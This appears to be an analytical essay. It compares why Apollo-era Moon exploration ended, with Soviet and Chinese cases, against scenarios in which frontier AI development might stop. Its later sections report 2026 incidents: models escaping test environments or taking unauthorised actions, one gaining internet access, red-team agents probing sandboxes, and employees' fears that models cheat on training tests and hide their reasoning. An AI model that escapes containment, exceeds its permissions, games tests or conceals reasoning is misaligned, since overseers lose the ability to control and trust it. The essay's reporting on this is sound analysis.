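The Soviet government seems to have increased spending on its Moon programme after losing the race in July 1969. This would be surprising if losing a race removed the motive as winning does. In an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, Charles Vick, who studied the programme's budget, said spending was almost flat from about 1964 to 1970. He said the government then added some 600 million roubles, and the budget fell slowly until 1974. Two of the four launches of the N1 Moon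 rocket also came after Apollo 11.

Some of this was probably inertia. But Soviet leaders also still wanted an achievement to match Apollo, whereas Nixon no longer needed one because the United States had won the race. Chertok recalls that after the first two N1 failures his superiors were tormented by the need to find something to make up for them.

In the autumn of 1969 a group of engineers proposed a space station to the Soviet leadership. A rival bureau had half-finished station hulls in a factory, and the group thought it could equip the hulls with systems from the Soyuz, the existing crew capsule, in about a year. The engineers expected their own chief designer, Vasily Mishin, to object, so they bypassed him and went to Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. The government approved the plan in February 1970. Salyut 1, the world's first space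 station, reached orbit in April 1971, two years before Skylab.

The Soviet Union could therefore still be first to launch a station, using a rocket that already flew. The station also took people away from the lunar programme. At a meeting in December 1969, the designer Konstantin Feoktistov warned that everyone would leave to work on the station and that the lunar programme would have to be delayed by two or three years. Chertok, who was one of the group, suggested using the delay to redesign the expedition so that at least two cosmonauts could land in 1975. The minister in charge, Sergei Afanasyev, advised him never to mention that date.

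By 1974 the leadership no longer believed the N1's engines would become reliable. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* describes a meeting Ustinov called in early May. Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Academy of Sciences, admitted that no scientific project justified the N1 and said the Moon was no longer a priority for scientists. Everyone present agreed to stop. Later that month the government replaced Mishin with Valentin Glushko, an old critic of the N1. Glushko ended work on it within weeks, although two more rockets were almost ready to fly.

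The Soviet leaders still wanted to impress people. That August, Ustinov told the designers that the Moon was still their main task and that he wanted a programme in which "each year something big happens". Glushko proposed a lunar expedition in 1981 and Mars flights from 1983, for 12 billion roubles. Ivan Serbin, another party official, replied that the country didn't have that much money.

The Soviet government did pay for a shuttle. Soviet analysts had calculated that the American shuttle could dip into the atmosphere and drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, and Keldysh argued that the country needed an equivalent. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in 1988. Energia, the rocket that launched it, could lift about as much as the N1 was supposed to, but the Soviet Union never used it to send anyone to the Moon.

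### Which explanations fit both countries

The Soviet record counts against the view that accidents ended crewed exploration beyond low Earth orbit. Four cosmonauts had died on Soviet space flights by the end of June 1971, three of them while returning from Salyut 1. The Soviet government kept sending crews to space stations but abandoned its Moon rocket, which had never carried anyone.

Cost and the lack of any return fit better. Siddiqi estimates that the Soviet lunar programme cost 4 to 4.5 billion roubles, or $12 billion to $13.5 billion at early 1970s prices. That is about half of what Apollo cost, and the Soviet economy was smaller. The military also saw little use for such a large rocket. In 1974 officials pointed out that the heaviest Soviet spy satellite weighed only 12 tonnes.

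Lock-in can't have depended entirely on American politics, since the Soviet space stations also tied up people and money for decades. But the N1 had a large workforce behind it too, and its supporters couldn't save it. Officers at the launch site held an all-night meeting and wrote to the Party Congress in protest. The head of one contractor wrote to the Central Committee, where an acquaintance asked him to take the letter back. In the United States, his state's senators might have supported him. Even so, the Soviet industry kept its work, on stations and then on Buran, much as NASA's centres had kept theirs on the Shuttle.

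The race explains the start of the Soviet Moon programme better than its end. Losing made a landing less valuable, but the government still wanted some other success. It could abandon the programme without embarrassment because it had never admitted to having one, and Soviet censors did not let journalists write about it until 1989. The American Moon flights were televised, so Nixon had to worry about how stopping them would look.

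None of the American explanations includes the most obvious Soviet cause, the failure of the N1 rocket. If the N1 had flown properly in 1971, cosmonauts might well have landed on the Moon a few years after Apollo. Chertok thought so, though he had spent years on the project and was writing long afterwards. The Soviet Union also followed the United States in trying to reach the Moon and later in building a shuttle, so its case is at best only a partly independent test of the explanations.

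### China

China is a more independent test because it faced the question much later. It launched its first astronaut in 2003 and finished building its own space station in 2022. Neufeld cites a Chinese official who said in 2021 that a crewed Moon landing was possible around 2030, and in 2023 China's human spaceflight agency made 2030 its target.

The plan uses two Long March 10 rockets for each landing. One will launch a lander called Lanyue and the other a crew capsule called Mengzhou. They will meet in orbit around the Moon, and two astronauts will go down to the surface. Launching the mission in two pieces lets China manage with a rocket that can lift about 70 tonnes into low Earth orbit, half of what an Apollo Saturn V put there. All of this hardware is new, and China has been testing it piece by piece:

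| Date | Test |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Mengzhou's escape system pulled the capsule away from the ground, as it would have to if a rocket failed on the pad |
| August 2025 | Lanyue practised landing and taking off at a site in Hebei that imitates the Moon's weaker gravity |
| August and September 2025 | Engineers fired seven first-stage engines together on the ground |
| February 2026 | A Long March 10 first stage carried Mengzhou up on a short flight, and the capsule escaped at the moment of greatest air pressure |

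These tests covered the stages at which the N1 failed, but none put the capsule or the lander into orbit. The 2030 target is believable, but the hardest tests are still to come. China has to show that the three-core version of the rocket works and that the two spacecraft can dock near the Moon.

China's programme is evidence against the idea that prestige can motivate only one visit to the Moon. Americans landed in 1969, so a country that cared only about being first would not go, and China is no closer than NASA to making money from sending people. Neufeld borrows the idea of a "space club" from the Israeli policy expert Deganit Paikowsky. Countries join at different levels, and so far only Russia, the United States and China have reached the level of launching their own people. A member can gain from reaching the next level even if another country got there long ago.

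This isn't quite the opposite of Kennedy's motive, though, because a landing would still be China's first and, if Artemis slips, the world's first since 1972. China's actions after a landing will be better evidence about prestige. If it lands a few crews and then loses interest, as the United States did, that would suggest a country has to reach each level of achievement only once to gain the status. China says it wants to build a research station on the Moon with Russia in the 2030s, but that may not happen. Nixon said in 1970 that Americans would eventually go to Mars, and they still haven't.

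The view that Apollo was an exception requires a rough estimate of when people would have landed on the Moon without the race, and China's programme provides one. If China meets its target, it will land 27 years after launching its first astronaut. At the same pace, the United States, which launched its first astronaut in 1961, would have landed in 1988. This is only one case, and China could learn from Apollo and use much better computers. But it suggests that Apollo came about twenty years early, which would explain less than half of the gap.

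China is also developing its lunar vehicles while running a space station, so a station doesn't rule out going farther. A station may crowd out exploration only when the total space budget is fixed, and China's leaders don't publish their space budget.

### What changed before Artemis II

Four changes since 2004 might explain why the United States returned to the Moon. Any cause of the Artemis II flight must have come before the decision to build its vehicles, or at least before the decision to send them there.

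| Change | When | What it could have caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's centres and contractors needed work after the Shuttle | 2004 to 2011 | Orion and the SLS |
| A presidential directive made the Moon NASA's goal | 2017 | The flight's destination and the landing programme |
| Companies offered cheaper launches and fixed-price landers | Lander contracts in 2021 and 2023 | A landing, but not a flight around the Moon |
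| China announced a landing around 2030 | 2021 to 2023 | A faster schedule |

Among the causes of the return to the Moon, the people and companies left over from the Shuttle come first. Orion's origins go back further, to a planning exercise that NASA and the White House budget office began in 1999. But Neufeld writes that serious public discussion of NASA's direction started only because of the loss of Columbia in 2003. George W. Bush then decided to retire the Shuttle. The accident was therefore one of the causes of the return, even though it supposedly made Americans too cautious to explore.

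The directive of December 2017 was a choice, because although the SLS and Orion were already leading towards the Moon, a different president might have left a landing as a distant hope. Neufeld says that Vice President Mike Pence and NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, easily persuaded Donald Trump to back a landing by the end of 2024, a goal Neufeld calls nationalistic and blatantly political. That date would have fallen at the end of a second consecutive term for Trump.

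Commercial landers came too late to explain Artemis II, which didn't carry one, but they matter a great deal for the missions after it. NASA wanted two competing designs from the beginning, but according to SpacePolicyOnline, Congress didn't at first provide enough money for both. A government determined to win a race would probably have funded both.

China is the hardest of the four to place in time. Its landing target appeared after the SLS, Orion and the 2017 directive, so the target can't have caused any of them. But Americans were worrying about China long before that. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, said in 2007 that he expected the Chinese to reach the Moon before Americans returned. Three years later the government cancelled Constellation, the programme that was supposed to take Americans back. Pence spoke of a new space race in 2019, after a Chinese probe had landed on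 the far side of the Moon. Rivalry with China may have helped win support for returning to the Moon, but it wasn't enough by itself to save Constellation.

Competition with China has probably had more effect recently. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA tried to speed up both landers in 2025 as it became more likely that China would land first. In October 2026 Jared Isaacman said that NASA must move with urgency "as strategic competitors pursue a permanent presence beyond Earth". This shows how NASA justifies the programme, though an agency that wants money has good reason to mention a rival.

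Spending is a better guide than speeches to why the United States is returning to the Moon. In The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, March 2026* (2026), Dreier notes that Artemis spending had reached a new high of nearly $10 billion a year, or about 40% of NASA's budget, after Congress added money. Competition doesn't easily explain all of this spending, because Congress set aside almost $3 billion for the station near the Moon, which isn't needed for a first landing and which NASA may not build.

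NASA's staffing looks even less like part of a race. Dreier reports that about one in five employees left in 2025, which cut the workforce to about 14,000, its smallest since before Kennedy's 1961 speech. In the first years of Apollo, it grew from about 10,000 to nearly 35,000. NASA was also still changing its plans for Artemis in 2026, whereas Apollo's managers had decided by 1962, seven years before the landing, how to reach the Moon's surface.

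Neufeld gives three political reasons for expecting Artemis to last: the industry's support in Congress, great-power status and competition from China. These explain less well how it began. The industry's support and the desire for great-power status both existed in 1971, and for decades they kept astronauts in low Earth orbit. The first change was that the Shuttle was ending and the industry needed something else to build.

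Neufeld also suggests that reaching low Earth orbit has lost some of its value as a sign of great-power status now that private companies can take paying passengers there. Companies began launching such passengers in their own capsules only in 2021, so this can't have prompted Artemis either, but it may make retreating to orbit less attractive than it was for Nixon.

### If things had gone differently

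People who disagree about why exploration stopped also disagree about what would have restarted it or kept it going. The table shows what each explanation would most naturally lead us to expect in three possible histories.

| Explanation | NASA keeps building Saturn Vs | Cosmonauts land in 1969 or soon after | The Shuttle is as cheap as promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The race was won | A few more landings, then other uses for the rocket | The race moves on to a Moon base or Mars | More flights in orbit, none to the Moon |
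| It cost too much | Landings continue while they stay fairly cheap | Both countries stop when the money runs out | Lunar flights resume in the 1980s or 1990s |
| It earned nothing | Landings end anyway | Landings end a few years later | Satellites and laboratories, but no lunar trade |
| Accidents | Landings continue until a crew dies | Governments accept more danger for longer | Flights continue until the first disaster |
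| Lock-in | Saturn's workforce keeps the rocket flying | Contractors get a larger programme to defend | The Shuttle becomes even harder to replace |
| Apollo was an exception | Ordinary budgets allow an occasional flight | The exception lasts longer | The normal return comes earlier |

The first history has partly happened, because governments have several times had a heavy rocket and not used it to send a crew to the Moon. Two Saturn Vs went to museums, the Soviet Union scrapped its last N1s, and Energia flew twice and then stopped. This suggests that having the means to go isn't enough. But nobody's job depends on a stored rocket, while thousands depend on a working factory, as the SLS has shown, so someone who believes in lock-in can reasonably say that the stored rockets don't test the idea.

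Keeping the Saturn V in production would probably also have meant giving up the Shuttle. In fiscal 1972 NASA spent $775 million on Apollo, nearly a quarter of its budget, and got very little new hardware for it. It couldn't have paid for regular landings, new Saturn Vs and the Shuttle on the roughly $3.3 billion that Nixon allowed. If NASA had kept the Saturn V, it might have used the rocket mostly to launch space stations like Skylab.

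The race would have mattered most if the Soviets had landed on the Moon. Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* says cosmonauts might have got there first despite their late start, but had lost their chance by the end of 1968. The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, hadn't flown by then, so a landing in 1969 would have required almost everything to work the first time. A Soviet landing in about 1973 is easier to imagine.

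By Kennedy's reasoning, the United States would have answered a Soviet first with a bigger one. The television series *For All Mankind* extends this idea to Mars. But American officials already knew a good deal about the Soviet programme. A spy satellite photographed a mock-up of the N1 on its launch pad in December 1967, and James Webb, who had access to such intelligence, still stopped buying parts for more Saturn Vs the following August. A public Soviet landing would have put more pressure on a president than a secret photograph. Even so, Johnson had refused to fund a successor to Apollo while the race was still undecided, so a Soviet success might have extended the Moon flights by only a few years.

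The third history supports the cost view less than it appears to. Under the 1972 forecasts, six Shuttle flights could have put an Apollo-sized load into orbit for less than $60 million, compared with about $390 million to carry out a Moon landing. But NASA would still have needed a lander and a capsule that could survive the return from the Moon. The forecasts also had the Shuttle flying far more often for about the same yearly cost, so a successful Shuttle would have left NASA with no more money for exploration unless customers paid for their launches. Falcon 9 did later make launches cheap, and they were used mostly for satellites.

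### What to watch for

The next few years could help distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose Americans land in 2028 and China follows in 2030. If Congress then cuts Artemis sharply, as it cut NASA around the time of Apollo, rivalry was probably sustaining the programme. If the budget stays about the same, Neufeld's argument about jobs and great-power status will look stronger. A long delay or cancellation of China's landing would be a clearer test, because it would remove the competition while the American contractors stayed.

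The fate of the SLS rocket could show whether jobs or status matters more to politicians. Dreier expects the White House to again propose cancelling the rocket after a few flights and relying on Starship, while Congress has prepared legislation that mostly keeps things as they are. If the SLS is cancelled and crews still go to the Moon, politicians must want something from the flights besides jobs at the old factories. If Congress keeps the rocket but lets the landings slip year after year, jobs probably mattered most.

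Starship could test the cost explanation much better than Falcon 9 has, because it is large enough to take people to the Moon. If it becomes cheap and reliable, and other governments or private groups start buying lunar flights, then cost was holding them back. India is one possible customer, since it has said it wants to land one of its own astronauts on the Moon by 2040. If flights become cheap and still only the United States and China go, then the others mainly lacked a reason to go.

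NASA resumed Shuttle flights after the fatal Challenger and Columbia accidents. If a crew died on the Moon and the government ended the landings even though the money and the rivalry were still there, the accident view would have its first clear case.

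## Which of the explanations could apply to frontier AI

People who compare AI with Apollo usually compare spending. TechRadar cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, compared with $250 billion to $300 billion in today's money for Apollo. AI spending is also far larger as a share of the economy, according to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*.

Others treat Apollo as an example to follow. An article on the national security site Lawfare argues that the United States should develop AI through an open project involving the whole of society, like Apollo, rather than a secret one like the Manhattan Project. Such a project would probably need a different source of funding. As an article in Communications of the ACM points out, Apollo was part of a dramatic expansion of federal spending, whereas companies and investors pay for most AI.

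The essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents NASA's step-by-step test flights as a model for testing AI. Its claim that NASA never skipped a step is too generous, because NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar module.

Little has been published on whether AI development could stop the way Apollo did, so any answer is mostly inference from the history of spaceflight.

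### How AI differs from Apollo

Apollo's only customer was the US government, and when it lost interest, nobody else wanted to pay for Moon landings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more than 11,900 customers in September 2026 that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). No single customer could end the business by leaving. But only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models, so far fewer people would have to agree to stop developing them than to stop using AI.

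Kennedy's goal was to land a crew on the Moon, and everyone could see whether that had happened. AI developers are trying to make models more capable, and they can always try to build a better one. Some are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, but nobody knows how much more development that will take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that we can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be because we don't know what the technology will look like. He wrote that nobody two hundred years ago could have made a convincing case that chemical rockets would or would not reach the Moon.

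Models have improved enormously since Brooks wrote that, but there is still no agreed way to tell when AGI is a "Manhattan Project" away, the question in the subtitle of *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). Kennedy could set a deadline for a Moon landing in 1961 because engineers already knew roughly what it would require.

AI knowledge is also easier to keep than Apollo's was. NASA lost its Saturn V factories and teams after Apollo and had to pay for new ones later. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Lawfare describes the global spread of AI since 2017 as "rapid and irreversible". The newest models spread less because companies guard them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Teams could still break up and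 chips would age, but restarting AI development after a long stop would probably be much easier than returning to the Moon.

### Whether anyone can win

Winning the race to the Moon helped to end Apollo. Winning could also end AI development if governments were paying for it mainly to impress other countries and everyone could tell when somebody had won.

American officials talk about a race with China. The government's 2025 plan for AI has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which cites both, argues against such a race and doubts that one has really begun.

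AGI, the apparent finishing line for AI, is harder to identify than a Moon landing because people disagree about what would count. A company could announce that it had built AGI and its rivals could deny it, whereas nobody could seriously dispute a televised landing. The winner would also have good reasons to continue. A lead in AI could bring the United States military and commercial advantages that would shrink as China caught up. The Moon landing gave it no such advantages to protect, so in this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than Apollo.

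The prestige motive could still fade on its own. A government that had funded a showpiece AI project might declare victory and cut the budget, as Nixon did. At present that would make little difference to companies spending their investors' money.

Rivalry could also end by agreement. In 1961 and 1963 Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination with China on AI safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years,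 far longer than the American lead over China.

A deal would remove one of the main arguments against stopping, which is that the other side would carry on. The United States did not need the Soviet Union's consent to stop Apollo.

### What the frontier costs

Cost would stop AI development only if the next generation of models cost more than anyone was willing to pay. AI companies already spend much more than the government was spending on Apollo when it became unwilling to keep paying for the program.

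Apollo spending peaked in 1966 at roughly $3.8 billion, in a US economy of about $800 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Capital spending covers buildings, computers and other long-lasting equipment. We can estimate its share of the economy using a calculation by the investment firm Apollo Global Management (unrelated to the Moon programme), quoted in Fortune (2026). The firm put $646 billion at about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which implies a GDP of around $32 trillion.

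| Spending | Amount at the time | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo, 1966 | about $3.8 billion | about 0.5% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | about 0.7% |
| Four technology companies, capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.3% |
| The part of it that goes on AI, rough estimate | about $590 billion | about 1.8% |

The last row is the least reliable because the companies don't report AI spending separately. It uses percentages from AI Frontier, an anonymous website that attributes about 60% of Amazon's capital spending to AI and 85 to 95% of the others'. Some of the spending is also outside the United States, and much of the equipment will run existing models for customers instead of building new ones. But the table leaves out other companies and the salaries of AI researchers, while the Apollo figure covers the whole program. AI's share is probably at least three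 times Apollo's.

The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, their spending would reach about 14% of today's GDP in 2029, so its growth will have to slow within a few years. Slower growth would be much less severe than what happened to NASA, whose budget shrank after 1966. The companies' spending could level off at a very high amount, and they could still build better models as their methods improved.

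The price of running a model of a given ability has meanwhile fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that running a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, became 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. But Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

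Frontier models are getting more expensive while the models behind them get cheaper. If that continues, an obvious way for a company short of money to save is to stop training bigger models and sell the ones it has. Nixon's officials had a similar choice between the Moon and low Earth orbit.

AI has a big cost advantage over the Shuttle. NASA spread the Shuttle's fixed costs over four or five flights a year, but an AI company can spread the cost of training one model over millions of users. Even a very expensive model is affordable if enough people want it.

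### Whether AI pays

AI has many paying customers, so the lack of a financial return could stop frontier development only if those customers were content with the models they had and wouldn't pay enough for better ones.

So far customers have been paying much more each year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. Its quarterly revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after more than doubling in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, which Financial Express puts at $567 million.

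OpenAI's figures are less certain. *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays a report from investors that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. That revenue is equivalent to about $27 billion a year. But in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Either its revenue grew extraordinarily fast over the summer or the two figures measure different things.

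Whichever is right, the company depends on investors. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash from 2025 to 2029. At the rate reported for the second quarter of 2026, its operating losses would reach $115 billion in a little over two years. The comparison is rough because operating losses include some non-cash costs, such as shares for employees.

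### Pauses in 2026

Models from several AI companies broke out of their test environments or took unauthorised actions in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work. The table compares these pauses with the two Shuttle groundings.

| What stopped | Length | Cause | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle flights, 1986 | 32 months | Challenger; seven deaths | The US government |
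| Shuttle flights, 2003 | nearly 30 months | Columbia; seven deaths | The US government |
| Some of OpenAI's training, August 2026 | two weeks | A security incident, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be very good at hacking | OpenAI |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access | OpenAI |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | The model needed more time to meet safety standards | OpenAI |
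| Start of training for Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | at least six weeks | Precaution | Anthropic |

OpenAI's two training pauses, in August and September, lasted 25 days in all, compared with just over five years for the Shuttle groundings. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the two-week August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the September pause.

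AI moves much faster than spaceflight, so a delay of a few weeks matters more. But the groundings stopped all of NASA's own crewed launches, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models and launched new ones during the autumn. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei has said Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Even that was a delay in releasing a finished model, not a halt in development.

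OpenAI did find real faults when it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the flaws were previously unknown and that the company fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

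NASA also had to fix its faults before the Shuttle could fly again, but outside investigators had examined the wreckage and published their findings. The AI companies decide for themselves when they have done enough. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training its next model or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in an October prospectus that it was delaying training by more than a month. This is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

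The government owned the Shuttle, and the United States had no other vehicle that could take people to orbit. During the grounding after Columbia, American astronauts could reach the space station only on Russian spacecraft. By contrast, if OpenAI stopped, Anthropic and Google could carry on. Fear of an accident could therefore end frontier development only if all the leading companies shared it, or if governments could order them to stop. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block releases, internal use or training, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

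Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He recommends to Congress that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

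Some of the people who build the models are more worried. Mills's report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her findings, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees wanted to halt training, while others thought they could fix the problems. The employees worried that models learn to cheat on the tests used to train them and that the most advanced ones increasingly hide their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

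The history of spaceflight suggests that accidents interrupt a programme without ending it, as long as somebody still wants to continue. But astronauts volunteer knowing the danger, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who never agreed to take part. Those people might be much less forgiving than Americans were after Challenger, when 80% wanted to keep flying the Shuttle.

Caution also has a measurable cost in AI, but nobody has managed to work out its cost for NASA. 刘 reports that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. This raises expenses, but by much too little to make development unaffordable.

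### Whether the field could be stuck

Lock-in would apply to frontier AI if the industry had committed so heavily to one kind of AI that it couldn't switch to a better one. Nearly all the leading systems are large language models, which learn by predicting text and then improve through further training. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they get. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn how the world works and plan by predicting the results of their actions. If he is right, companies are building the equivalent of the Shuttle, which was impressive but couldn't go beyond low Earth orbit.

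The spending commitments are large. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

But the language models have kept passing tests that critics thought would stop them. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles François Chollet published in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Its o3 model reached 87.5% that December, though at a very high computing cost. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library say they have verified the proof.

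These results make it hard to call language models a dead end, but they don't completely refute LeCun. Mathematics is convenient for training because a computer can check a proof, whereas much of his criticism concerns the physical world. Lock-in can also happen when the present method works, as it did with the Shuttle, which flew 133 successful missions. It depends on whether a better method exists, which can't be determined from high test scores.

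If something better does appear, AI companies should find it easier to switch than NASA did. The chips in their data centres can train many kinds of AI besides language models, including the kind LeCun wants, and companies replace the chips after several years anyway. People's expertise and investors' expectations may be harder to change.

Lock-in is more likely to keep frontier AI development going than to stop it. A company that has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing needs new products to sell, and a long pause would be very expensive. Daily Sabah reports that some employees fear executives will put profit before safety. Lock-in also kept the Shuttle flying after two disasters and later helped save Artemis.

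### An exceptional boom

If AI spending is as unusual as Apollo was, it could fall even if no new obstacle appears. Gisler and Sornette's idea that Apollo was a bubble seems to fit AI better in some ways, because AI investors are hoping for a profit. They have begun to have doubts. On 29 October 2026, after reporting their results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion or so in market value, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Only Microsoft was still bringing in more cash than it spent. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering raising $95 billion.

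The bad news was about slower growth in Google's search business as well as the cost of AI. But demand was strong. Quarterly revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion.

A loss of investor confidence could still abruptly slow frontier AI development. Companies that can't raise money have to rely on revenue from customers, and they would probably cut speculative research before the products that already earn money. Apollo had no customers, so its budget fell to what the government was willing to spend, but an AI crash would leave data centres, trained models and many thousands of businesses willing to pay to use them. That income could let some companies keep improving their models, though more slowly.

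### What a stop would look like

Crewed flight continued in low Earth orbit after Apollo, and the satellite industry grew. A similar stop in AI might be hard to notice at first. Companies would keep selling their models, which would become cheaper and spread into more offices, schools and machines. Revenue would grow, and companies would keep building data centres to serve the new users. But nobody would train a more capable model, and the best one available in 2035 might be little better than the best in 2027.

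Cost and weak returns could bring this about together. If the next model would cost ten times as much as the last, and most customers were happy with a cheap version of the one they had, no company would want to pay for the next one alone, even if every company was doing well. Governments could also bring it about by setting a limit. Amodei favors blocking the training or use of models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, according to UA.News. If such a limit never moved, AI development could continue only below it, much as crewed flights stayed in low Earth orbit for decades after Apollo.

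Progress in frontier AI could also seem to stop while continuing in private. Nobody could have hidden a Moon programme this way, at least in the United States. Mills's sources described a debate about keeping future models inside the companies. If that happened, the public would see the same products year after year while the companies used much better ones for their own research. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so private progress might be quick. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

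The pauses of 2026 don't look like the end of Apollo yet. After 1968 NASA never ordered parts for another Saturn V. In AI, the equivalent would be a company that finished a model and had no plan to train another. Orders for data centres alone wouldn't show that a company had such a plan, because it also needs them to run old models. OpenAI has resumed training. Anthropic plans to start on its next model in January 2027, but says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready.
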